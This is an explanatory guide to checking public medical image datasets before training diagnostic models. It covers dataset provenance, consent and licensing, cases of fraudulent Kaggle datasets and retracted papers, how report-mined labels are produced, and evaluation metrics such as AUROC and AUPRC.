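# Data Quality Checks for Public Medical Image Datasets Before Training a Diagnostic Model

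## What a public medical image dataset contains

A public medical image dataset is a collection of images from clinical care or research (X-rays, CT scans, photographs of the skin or retina) that anyone can download, sometimes after signing an agreement. Most include a label for each image, which gives a diagnosis or finding. Researchers use the images and labels to train diagnostic models, programs that estimate from a new image how likely the patient is to have a given disease.

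Hospitals used to keep medical images to themselves, and a typical research set covered tens or hundreds of patients. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) now lists more than 1,000 open datasets released between 2000 and 2025. It counts 502 datasets with two-dimensional images, 591 with three-dimensional scans (about 1.24 million scans in all) and 77 with video, and some datasets fall into more than one group. It lists 61 X-ray datasets with about 1.66 million images in total. A few of these have hundreds of thousands of images, but most have hundreds or thousands.

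These totals count files, which are a poor guide to the number of patients. The largest X-ray entry, CheXmask, accounts for some 676,800 of the 1.66 million, but it consists of lung outlines drawn on X-rays that other public datasets had already released. Microscope slides of tissue are so large that dataset makers cut each one into thousands of patches, and each patch counts as an image. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Project Imaging-X* similarly reports on its web page that image counts keep rising while coverage of patients has not grown in proportion. The project's table on Hugging Face also mistakenly lists diabetic retinopathy, an eye condition, as the disease for CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection.

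### From the hospital to the download

MIMIC-CXR, another large chest X-ray collection, is a useful example because its creators documented almost every step. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, started from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years, which gave 377,110 images from 65,379 patients. The dataset therefore excludes people who had chest X-rays only at routine appointments, and later cleaning cannot add them.

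Each diagnosis came as a text report that a radiologist dictated during ordinary care. The radiologist knew why the doctor had ordered the X-ray and had earlier images to compare, so the report draws on more than the image alone.

Next the team had to remove anything that could identify a patient. Hospitals store images as DICOM files, the international standard for medical imaging, and each file has a header with fields such as the patient's identifier, the date and time, and the kind of scanner. In their data preparation guide, *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data*, Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues (2025) list the view (from the front or from the side) and the side of the body among the important X-ray fields, and warn that both are often wrong. Johnson's team cleaned the headers and gave each patient a random number. They also shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount, to roughly the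 twenty-second century, which preserved the intervals between that patient's X-rays but not the season or the day of the week.

Some images contained identifying text, because X-ray machines can print names and dates directly into the picture. Software searched for such text and covered anything suspicious with black boxes. Two people then checked each of 6,900 images and found no identifying details left. In a hand-checked sample of 2,238 reports, the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, which the team deleted. The team also removed a few X-rays of the pelvis and abdomen that had been included by mistake. They made no other changes to the images, so some show badly positioned patients and some have the wrong orientation in the header.

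This release has reports but no labels. A second release, MIMIC-CXR-JPG, adds the labels. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), its makers converted the images to JPG and ran two programs over the text of the reports. A label that software extracts from a report without looking at the image is a report-mined label. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains that the label file has a 1 where the report mentions a finding as present, a 0 where the report rules it out, a −1 where the wording is ambiguous, and a blank where the report does not mention it. A yes-or-no model needs every label to be yes or no, so whoever trains it has to decide how to treat a −1. *RTEX*, a system that tags and captions X-rays, counts ambiguous mentions as yes. Another team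 could count them as no and so train on different labels from the same download.

Some collections have stronger evidence behind their labels, such as a biopsy of a skin lesion or review by a panel of specialists. The reference standard is the best available way to establish the true diagnosis. Applying it to hundreds of thousands of images is expensive, so the largest collections tend to rely on software for their labels.

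Johnson and colleagues released MIMIC-CXR through PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Users must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone. After that, the makers have little control over what happens to the data. Anyone with a copy of a dataset can crop it, convert it, merge it with another and upload the result to a hosting platform such as Kaggle or Hugging Face, where any user can publish data. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found 640 datasets on Kaggle related to a single archive of skin images. On Hugging Face they found a copy of MIMIC-CXR without documentation or any reference to its source.

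### The parts of a dataset, and what copies lose

A dataset is usually a folder of image files and a spreadsheet with one row per image. A row might contain a file name, the label "pneumonia", a patient identifier, the patient's age and sex, the hospital and the view. The columns that describe the image and the patient, rather than the diagnosis, are the metadata. A well-made dataset also has a licence, an account of its provenance (who collected the images, when, where, from whom and why, and how the labels were produced) and a split, which assigns each image to either the training set, which the model learns from, or the test set, which developers use to measure the model's performance.

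Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that dataset copies on hosting platforms often retain only the images and disease labels. The loss is easy to overlook because a programmer needs nothing else to start training. Without patient identifiers, nobody can reliably tell whether two X-rays taken a month apart show the same person. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. The hospital and scanner columns also matter because a model may learn to recognise the machine that took the image. Age and sex often cannot be recovered from the image, and without them a developer cannot check whether the model does worse for some patients than for others.

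Original releases have gaps too. Of the ten highly cited medical datasets in the same study, six clearly gave a patient identifier for each case, and fewer than half came with a licence. MedMNIST, a popular collection of medical images in a uniform format, has permanent storage and version control but no patient demographics, scanner details or patient-level split. LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung CT scans, has no predefined split, according to *VIDS* (2026), a proposal for a dataset standard. Some of the gaps are deliberate. Every extra detail about a patient makes re-identification a little easier, so dataset makers have to balance metadata against privacy, according to *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025).

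The split an image belongs to can indicate how it was labelled. CheXpert has 223,458 chest X-rays from 64,925 patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that software extracted the training labels from radiology reports, while radiologists labelled the 200 studies in the validation set and the 500 in the test set (a study is one examination, which may include several images). Pooling and reshuffling the folders mixes the two kinds of label, with no record of which is which.

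After a dataset is released, its makers correct errors, and other researchers add labels or find faults. Some of the original CheXpert team later published a datasheet, a structured description of the data, but the dataset's own page doesn't link to it. Someone who downloads the data from the official source can therefore miss the datasheet.

### The example collection

The example dataset is invented and contains 10,000 chest X-rays from 4,000 patients at two hospitals, with 1,000 images labelled pneumonia. An invented dataset makes it easier to see what each check does, because real datasets usually have several faults at once and nobody knows the right answers.

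| | Images | Labelled pneumonia | Share labelled pneumonia | Age missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 7,500 | 400 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Hospital B | 2,500 | 600 | 24% | 1,500 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,500 |

Patients have 2.5 images each on average, so many of them must appear more than once. The pneumonia label is 4.5 times as common among hospital B's images as among hospital A's. The counts alone are not enough to determine why. Hospital B may treat sicker people, its staff may use the label more freely, or someone may have selected its pneumonia cases for the dataset. The patient's age is also missing from 60% of hospital B's images but from no others.

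### Training, testing and the usual scores

Developers normally divide a dataset into a large training set, a small validation set and a test set. *RTEX* split its data by patient, with shares of 70%, 10% and 20%. The model is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a training image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for a finding such as pneumonia. The training procedure compares this score with the image's label and adjusts the numbers to bring the score closer to the label, repeating this over the whole training set many times. The model therefore learns to reproduce the labels, whether or not they are right. Developers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end to estimate how well the model will do on new patients.

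Developers turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold, often 0.5, and classifying every image that scores above it as positive. Suppose the test set has 2,000 images from the example collection, 200 of them labelled pneumonia, and the model classifies 340 images as positive, 160 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of cases that have the disease | 200 / 2,000 = 10% |
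| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the model calls positive | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy cases that the model calls negative | 1,620 / 1,800 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive calls that are correct | 160 / 340 = 47% |

Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, is 89% here. A program that labeled every image healthy would reach 90%, so accuracy is a bad guide when most cases are healthy.

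Sensitivity and specificity each concern one group, the diseased or the healthy. PPV mixes the two groups, and so it changes with prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At a clinic where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, the same model would raise 16 correct alarms and 198 false ones among 2,000 images, and its PPV would drop to 7.5%.

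All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold, but two summary scores cover every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases called positive as the threshold is lowered. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall). A common way to compute it is to go down the list of images from the highest score, note the PPV at each diseased image, and average these values.

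A six-image example shows how AUROC and AUPRC differ. Two diseased images score 0.8 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, so AUROC is 0.75. The diseased images rank second and third by score, where PPV is 1/2 and 2/3, so AUPRC is the average, 0.58. Replacing each healthy image with ten that have the same score leaves AUROC at 0.75 but moves the diseased images to eleventh and twelfth place, which lowers AUPRC to 0.13.

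Because a rare disease has this effect, *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, favours AUPRC at low prevalence, where AUROC can look misleadingly high. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* notes that a model that scores at random gets an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence. That baseline is 0.33 for the six images and 0.05 for the enlarged set, so an AUPRC of 0.13 on the enlarged set is poor but still better than chance.

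### Good enough for what?

Whether a dataset is good enough depends on its use. A student learning to write training code can use an anonymous Kaggle copy with no patient identifiers and doubtful labels. A researcher comparing two algorithms needs more than that, because if the same patients appear in the training and test sets, the algorithm that memorises better may score higher. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a checklist for clinicians. The checklist starts with the intended task, since data that suit diagnosis may not suit predicting how a patient will fare, and it sorts datasets into four grades, from "not ready" through "exploratory only" to "AI-ready". The team based the grades on the literature and its own expertise, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict which models succeed.

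A dataset has to meet the highest standard when it is used to train a model meant for patients, and a high test score does not show that it meets that standard. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues stress in *In the Picture* that a dataset is always a proxy for a clinical problem: a model may detect cancer very well in the test images without leading to earlier diagnosis or fewer deaths. The example collection is good enough for practice as it stands. If it were used to train a pneumonia detector for a third hospital, the developers could not say what either hospital meant by "pneumonia", or whether the model had learned to recognise the disease or only images from hospital B.

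## Finding out where the images and labels came from

The provenance check traces a downloaded copy back to the hospitals that took the images. The developers look for the original release, read the accompanying paper, and compare their copy with the release. Then they establish who the patients were, how the diagnoses were made, and whether they have the right to use the images. Most of this work is reading, and it comes before the other checks because a bad result can make them pointless.

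### From the copy to the original release

Copies far outnumber originals on the hosting platforms. Kaggle had 640 datasets related to ISIC, an archive of skin images that several competitions used between 2016 and 2020, and Hugging Face had 27 more. In May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that the original ISIC datasets took up 38 gigabytes and the related ones on Kaggle 2.35 terabytes, about sixty times as much. Some of the related datasets added something useful, such as outlines of the lesions, but several heavily downloaded versions (about 13,000 downloads) lacked a source or a licence. Kaggle also had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to INBreast, a collection of mammograms. One INBreast uploader described the upload as just a backup.

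Some research datasets include images from others. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 1,034 public datasets with about 565,000 three-dimensional images and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. These overlaps built up even though careful researchers made many of the datasets. The liver scans of LiTS, for example, also circulate under the name MSD03. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG each include them, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later incorporated both of those datasets. Kirchhoff and colleagues also list twelve earlier collections. They rate the provenance information of ten as limited, and the other two give only file names, so users have to work out the rest themselves.

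The hosting page may cite the original release. If it doesn't, a web search for the dataset's name, the number of images or the pattern of the file names will often find it. The name alone can be misleading. For example, Jiménez-Sánchez's team found a Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" that contained heart scans. ACDC is a set of heart scans, while ACDC-LungHP is a set of lung tissue slides. One of the ten Kaggle copies of PAD-UFES-20, another skin dataset, contained images from ISIC.

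To compare the copy with the original, developers can check the number of images and patients, the spreadsheet columns, and the list of possible labels, then open a few dozen images side by side. If images are missing from the copy, someone chose which ones to drop. If the copy has a label that the original lacks, someone added it, and the developers need to know who and on what evidence.

Fingerprint images used to predict blood type are an extreme case. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported high accuracy on this task using several collections on Kaggle. According to the news article *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026), the images appear to come from one original, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which has no information on blood type. Lars Kooijman, one of the researchers in Australia who raised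 the problem, considers the data fake and wants journals to retract the papers. Checking the original dataset would have shown that it had no blood type labels.

Papers can also be wrong about what a dataset contains. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested lie detection from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, on two datasets. One of the datasets was Wolsink's own, which contains no EEG recordings.

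In the example collection, suppose the hosting page names no source, but the files from hospital A share an unusual prefix, and a search for it leads to a release by that hospital, with a paper. The original has 7,800 images and the copy has 7,500. Comparing file names shows that whoever made the copy dropped the 300 images that the original marks as uncertain for pneumonia. The share labelled pneumonia is 5.3% in the copy, but it could be from 5.1% to 9.0% in the original, depending on how many of the uncertain cases count as pneumonia. A test on the copy will probably overstate the model's accuracy, because it leaves out uncertain cases that hospital A's doctors still see. A similar search finds no source for hospital B's 2,500 images.

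### Who the patients were and how anyone knew the diagnosis

The paper published with an original release should explain how the dataset's creators chose the patients. The MIMIC-CXR paper explains this well enough for a reader to infer which patients are missing. Other releases come with much less documentation. *VIDS* audited four well-known datasets and gave them an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance, largely because nobody had recorded who made each annotation.

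Documentation may also state who checked the labels without adequately explaining how. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* tested software that builds a model without programming, using public X-rays whose documentation states that a consultant surgeon verified the fracture labels. The documentation lacks the details needed to judge that process, such as whether the surgeon had follow-up images or only the picture in the dataset. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a study of eye photographs, is more exact about one of its sources, ODIR-5K. Trained readers labelled the images under quality control, with one reading per eye and no report of a second opinion to settle doubtful cases. A developer can take this modest standard into account.

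Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, turned such questions into a score. They took nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a guideline of 27 items that, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, sets out what authors should report about a prediction model. The paper's abstract and ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026) describe the ground that the nine items cover. The items ask who collected the data, where, when, why, how and under what conditions. They also ask whether the patients were real, whether an ethics committee gave approval, and how the collectors sampled the patients. An image dataset needs an explicit answer about its labels as well. For the example collection, the answers might look like this:

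| Question | Hospital A (7,500 images) | Hospital B (2,500 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | The hospital's radiology department | Unknown |
| Where? | One emergency department | Unknown, as the hosting page gives no name or city |
| When? | 2014 to 2018 | Unknown |
| Why? | To build a research database | Unknown |
| How, and under what conditions? | Export of X-rays from ordinary care | Unknown |
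| Were the patients real? | Yes, the paper describes the hospital records | Probably, but nothing confirms it |
| Did an ethics committee approve? | Yes, the paper gives the approval number | Unknown |
| How did the collectors choose patients? | All adults with a chest X-ray in those years | Unknown |
| Where do the labels come from? | Software that read the radiology reports | Unknown |

The developers can work with hospital A's data because they know how its labels arose, and they can go on to measure how often the software erred. For hospital B, they can write to the uploader, and if no answer comes they should leave its images out of any model meant for patients. They will be strongly tempted to keep those images, because hospital B supplies 600 of the collection's 1,000 pneumonia labels.

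### Two tables that reached the clinic

Gibson and colleagues applied the nine items to two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both are tables of patient data, such as body mass index and smoking status, rather than images. They still show how widely data of unknown origin can spread, and image datasets could spread in the same way.

Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to the team's university, QUT (2026). The researchers could not establish that either one described real people. They also found thousands of repeated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual in real clinical data. Gibson and colleagues then found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical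 Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) adds that the studies came from 32 countries and that developers had built a further 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Authors made practical recommendations in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one paper whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another whose authors claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These claims of clinical use are the authors' own, so actual use may have been smaller.

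Several papers gave an origin for the stroke data, although the dataset itself gives none. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others named clinical volunteers, the consultancy McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the WHO. The accounts conflict, so most of them must be wrong, and Adrian Barnett, one of the study's authors, thinks most of the papers are "clearly lying". A developer who read only one of these papers would think the provenance check had succeeded. An origin stated in a paper that only uses the data is a lead until the developer traces it to the people who collected the data.

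By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables. Gibson and colleagues chose these datasets because they were popular and poorly documented, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of medical datasets on Kaggle have the same fault. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 of them to find out.

### Consent and licence

Developers need to check the licence, which sets out what users may do with the data, and whether the patients consented or an ethics committee waived consent. Finding a licence does not confirm consent or a waiver, and vice versa.

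The eye photograph study is a good model for documenting public datasets. For each one, it records the access route, original source, labelling procedure, de-identification status and licence. The terms differ. RFMiD has a Creative Commons licence that permits redistribution with attribution. ODIR-5K requires registration, and its terms allow research use but grant no right to redistribute the images. APTOS 2019 is covered by the rules of the Kaggle competition that released it. The researchers therefore published their code, label rules and split, but no images.

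Indexes and copies are unreliable guides to these terms. The website Papers with Code listed DRIVE, a set of retinal images, under a Creative Commons licence, but DRIVE's creators told Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues that they had never specified one. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, by the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), points to papers that describe the photographs from two retinal competitions, APTOS 2019 and the earlier EyePACS, as publicly available, although the organisers gave them only to entrants who accepted the rules. The post is a polemic, but some of its details can be checked. A 2022 paper that claimed to use EyePACS illustrated the dataset with images from a 2012 paper by ophthalmologists in Saudi Arabia, and the journal later published a correction crediting the 2012 paper.

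A licence is also invalid if the person who attached it had no rights to the images. An uploader can select "Creative Commons" from a menu for photographs copied from someone else's website. In such cases, searching for the photographs themselves helps trace their source.

### Searching the web for the images

A reverse image search finds web pages that contain a given picture or a similar one. It works best on photographs of faces, skin and eyes, which people publish in journals, on clinic websites and in the news.

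A Kaggle user uploaded a dataset of "droopy" faces as pictures of people with stroke, and described its 1,024 images as coming from different patients. Scrolling through them, Barnett recognised George Clooney, Angelina Jolie, Daniel Craig and Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, with some of the photographs appearing several times. A reverse image search by Barnett and Alexander Gibson showed that many of the other pictures depicted Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that can resemble a stroke but has a different cause. The dataset also included children and infants. The uploader's own description was enough to raise suspicion, since, as Smut Clyde notes, it said the images were "collected from google images" for an experiment in generating pictures. Even so, a paper in *Scientific Reports* used the dataset to train a model for detecting strokes in real time.

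Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes how Kaggle came to remove the dataset. Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but this had no effect. Barnett then matched four of its photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several of the four appeared to show a minor whose consent covered publication only in that journal. The journal complained to Kaggle about copyright, and Kaggle removed the dataset. The dataset's page now shows an error message with no explanation, so a developer who already has a copy cannot learn from the page that anything was wrong. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke paper on 29 June 2026, but at least two other papers published that year used the same images.

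For a large dataset, a random sample is enough to begin with. If 5% of the images came from web pages and the search engine recognised all of those, searching a sample of 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the engine recognised only half of them, the chance would fall to 78%, and the developers would need about 120 images to get back to 95%. Cropping, mirroring or recolouring a picture can defeat the search, so it is safer to plan for the lower recognition rate.

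The search would probably find nothing for the example collection, because hospital X-rays seldom appear on web pages. Finding nothing would be weak evidence in the collection's favour, because a genuine X-ray with an invented label would give the same result. A search also sends each image to an outside company, which the agreement that MIMIC-CXR users sign does not allow.

### Why later checks cannot repair a label of unknown origin

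In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism, added photographs of other children from the internet, and uploaded them all to Kaggle. The set had more than 2,900 faces, half labelled autistic and half not. Its stated purpose was to train programs to detect autism.

According to *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the publisher's investigators concluded that the dataset was unreliable and that its images lacked ethical approval or consent. Late in 2025 they marked 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters for retraction, and decided to remove the text of all but one. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had published 25 of those, and later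 attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, which are published warnings that stop short of retraction. PLOS One retracted two papers in December 2025. Elsevier and Wiley also acted, but *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that several papers from other publishers had not been retracted and were still available.

Kaggle had taken the dataset down by May 2022 for violating the site's terms, but Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users uploaded copies. Smut Clyde notes that one copy had grown to 3,374 images, and a paper in the journal *Heliyon* used it. When a Kaggle user objected to the lack of consent, Piosenka answered that all the images were publicly available. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, points out that putting a child's photograph online is not agreeing to its use in research.

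A deeper problem is that the labels reliably show only what kind of website each photograph came from. Clinicians diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, which is the reference standard, but nobody recorded who the children were, so nobody can look up or repeat an assessment. The Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop points out that there is no way to confirm whether any child in either half of the dataset has autism.

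The usual checks would not reveal the problem with this dataset. Removing duplicates would leave the remaining labels unchanged, and the classes are already balanced. Software for finding wrong labels looks for images whose label does not fit the pattern in the rest of the data, and here the pattern is the source website. It would flag the photographs that look out of place in their half, and relabelling them would make the labels match the websites even more closely. A high test score would not show that the labels are right, since a model could get one by recognising each website's style of photograph. The fingerprint papers also reported high accuracy, for blood types that the original collection did not contain.

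All of these methods compare labels with images or with other labels, so they can't show how somebody came to assign a particular diagnosis to a patient.

When a condition is visible on the image, as a fracture often is on an X-ray, specialists can read every image again and replace the old labels with new ones of known origin. Suppose a panel reviewed 100 of hospital B's pneumonia X-rays and agreed with 70 of the labels. The other 30 might include patients whose pneumonia a laboratory had confirmed although it hardly showed on the image, and others whom a clerk had mislabelled. Without provenance, the developers could not tell these two groups apart. They could use the panel's labels instead, but they would still not know how anyone had chosen the 2,500 patients. A panel cannot relabel face photographs for autism or stroke, because neither can be diagnosed from a still photograph of a face.

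### Are such data good enough as benchmarks?

Kaggle responded to the criticism by saying that synthetic data are legitimate on its site. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are for "benchmarking and development" and should not serve as primary evidence for medical research. The two tables did not break Kaggle's terms, and the site relies on users to report where their data came from.

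Made-up data is acceptable for learning to program or comparing algorithms. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 1,000 records from a public benchmark repository. The paper states that the documentation does not show whether the measurements came from real patients, so it uses the records only to test its method.

Data of unknown origin have limited value even as a benchmark. Suppose someone generated the diabetes table with a simple rule, such as a risk that rises steadily with age and weight. The algorithm that best recovered the rule would win the comparison, but its win would be weak evidence of how well it works on real patients, whose risk follows no such rule. Deliberate simulation is a respectable method because the researcher knows the rule and can allow for it, but outsiders don't know how the stroke and diabetes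 tables were produced.

Kaggle's reply also does not answer the main objection, that researchers had used the tables to make recommendations for patients, as most of the 125 studies did. A rule against clinical use cannot guide anyone if the dataset's page does not mention it. Kaggle does score datasets for "usability", and the score affects their place in search results, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect score, such as provenance entries as vague as "uses internet sources".

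Other repositories check data more thoroughly. Editors at PhysioNet vet each submission and can send it back if the expected metadata are missing. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* describes how the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them. Kaggle hosts over 550,000 datasets and could hardly do the same for all of them, but it could require uploaders of medical data to state whether the patients are real.

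### Are popular datasets safer?

Researchers who used the tables have offered a different defence, that many others had used them too. When Gibson and Barnett questioned a paper on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published work, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset and called it commonly accepted. The journal retracted that paper in April 2026. In July, researchers who had used the stroke table in another preprint defended it as "widely adopted", citing more than 100 articles. They took the figure from Barnett's own work, where the count was meant to show the scale of the problem.

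Earlier use of a dataset is good evidence of its quality only if the earlier users checked it. If 25 teams had each examined the data independently, with only a one-in-five chance of noticing a fault, the chance that all 25 missed it would be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. The faults in the stroke and diabetes tables were easy to find, since the tables came with no information about their origin and thousands of rows repeated others. That so many papers used the tables without mentioning these faults suggests that hardly any of the teams looked. One paper did acknowledge the missing provenance but still made clinical recommendations.

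Download counts are even weaker evidence. Kaggle rewards the uploaders of popular datasets with rankings and badges, which Barnett thinks some people use on their CVs. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a history of medical data sharing, reports that Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025. It also reports that many of the most active forum members in one recent biomedical challenge knew little about the medical subject, though their ideas were very useful. Such users choose a dataset because it loads easily and other people have published results to beat. Review articles then make these datasets look more respectable, which Barnett calls a kind of laundering because very few readers go back to the original papers.

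A well-documented dataset can improve as more people use it. Researchers have found serious faults in some of the best-known collections of chest X-rays and skin images, and users can now take those faults into account. This was possible because the images had a known source that researchers could check. When the source is unknown, wider use only adds to the number of papers that may have to be retracted. A long list of earlier papers can still help with the provenance check, because a few of their authors may have already traced the data, and their references can lead to the original release faster than a search for file names.

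## How labels are made and how to measure their reliability

Tracing hospital A's images to their original release showed that software had produced the pneumonia labels from the hospital's radiology reports, but not how often the software was wrong. The error rate depends partly on the labeling method, because each method has its own typical error.

| Method | What the label reflects | Typical error |
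|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to a report | Words in the report | Missing a negation, or confusing two meanings of a word |
| Language model applied to a report | The meaning of the report | Repeating what the radiologist left out or knew from the patient's history |
| One reader | One specialist's opinion of the image | Overlooking subtle findings, or drawing the line in an unusual place |
| Several readers who settle their disagreements | A shared opinion of the image | Giving a firm answer where the image cannot settle the matter |
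| Biopsy or clinical follow-up | The disease in the patient | Covering only patients whose doctors ordered the test |

### How rules turn a healthy X-ray into a case of pneumonia

The simplest program would search a report for the word "pneumonia" and label the image positive whenever the word appeared, even in "No evidence of pneumonia." This mistake would be common because radiologists often mention a disease to rule it out. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021), a datasheet for CheXpert, lists 19,448 training images whose reports mention pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as present and 56,341 whose reports rule it out.

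Programs that label radiology reports have rules for negation. *NegBio* (2017) presents the program used to label ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The program analyses the grammar of each sentence to check whether a word such as "no" applies to the finding. *Radiology Text Analysis System (RadText)* (2022), a toolkit that includes NegBio, gives the example "There is no pneumonia or pneumothorax", where the program correctly marks pneumothorax as absent.

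The labeller that the CheXpert team wrote, which other researchers also used on MIMIC-CXR, has three steps:

1. It searches the report's closing summary, the Impression, for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It compares each mention with rules for uncertainty, then rules for negation, then more rules for uncertainty. If no rule matches, it counts the mention as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. A single positive mention makes the label positive, whatever the other mentions are.

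The order of the rules in step 2 matters for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a negation rule could easily misclassify. The original paper, *CheXpert* (2019), explains that checking for some kinds of uncertainty before negation solved this problem.

The default in step 2 produces a false positive when a radiologist words a negation in a way the rules do not cover. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with lymphoma and a fever, in which the radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, so the radiologist was ruling pneumonia out, yet the image is labeled pneumonia. Probably no negation rule connects "no", which modifies "consolidation", to "pneumonia", which comes after "to suggest",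 so the mention counts as positive by default. A plain "no pneumonia" elsewhere in the Impression would not correct the label, because of step 3.

Developers test labelling programs against reports that people have labelled by hand. The CheXpert team compared its labeller with two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports, and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) uses 687 hand-labelled reports. Both tests measure how well the software reads text, without checking the labels against the X-rays.

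### Language models read the reports better

Trained text models began to replace rules around 2020. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, reports that CheXbert, one of the first, clearly outperformed the rule-based labellers. General-purpose language models have since performed even better, and developers need only written instructions to use them.

*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared rules, 22 language models and eight radiologists on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. Each filled in the same 14 fields from the report text. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, was 0.81 for the rules, 0.92 for the radiologists and 0.98 for the best language models. A combination that used a language model only where the rules had failed scored 0.99 and took one hour, compared with 32 hours for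 the radiologists.

The result for the combination is partly circular, because Fink and colleagues accepted the rules' output as correct wherever it matched the template exactly, and the combination kept that output unchanged. They checked 400 of the accepted entries for hidden errors and found none, so the error rate is probably below 0.75% (3 divided by 400, a standard approximation). The circularity therefore had little effect here. However, these reports followed a template, and ordinary dictated reports are harder to label.

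In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. The exception was lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where only 79.4% matched. Radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy disagreements where one label was clearly correct, and in 72 of 97 disagreements about the other abnormalities.

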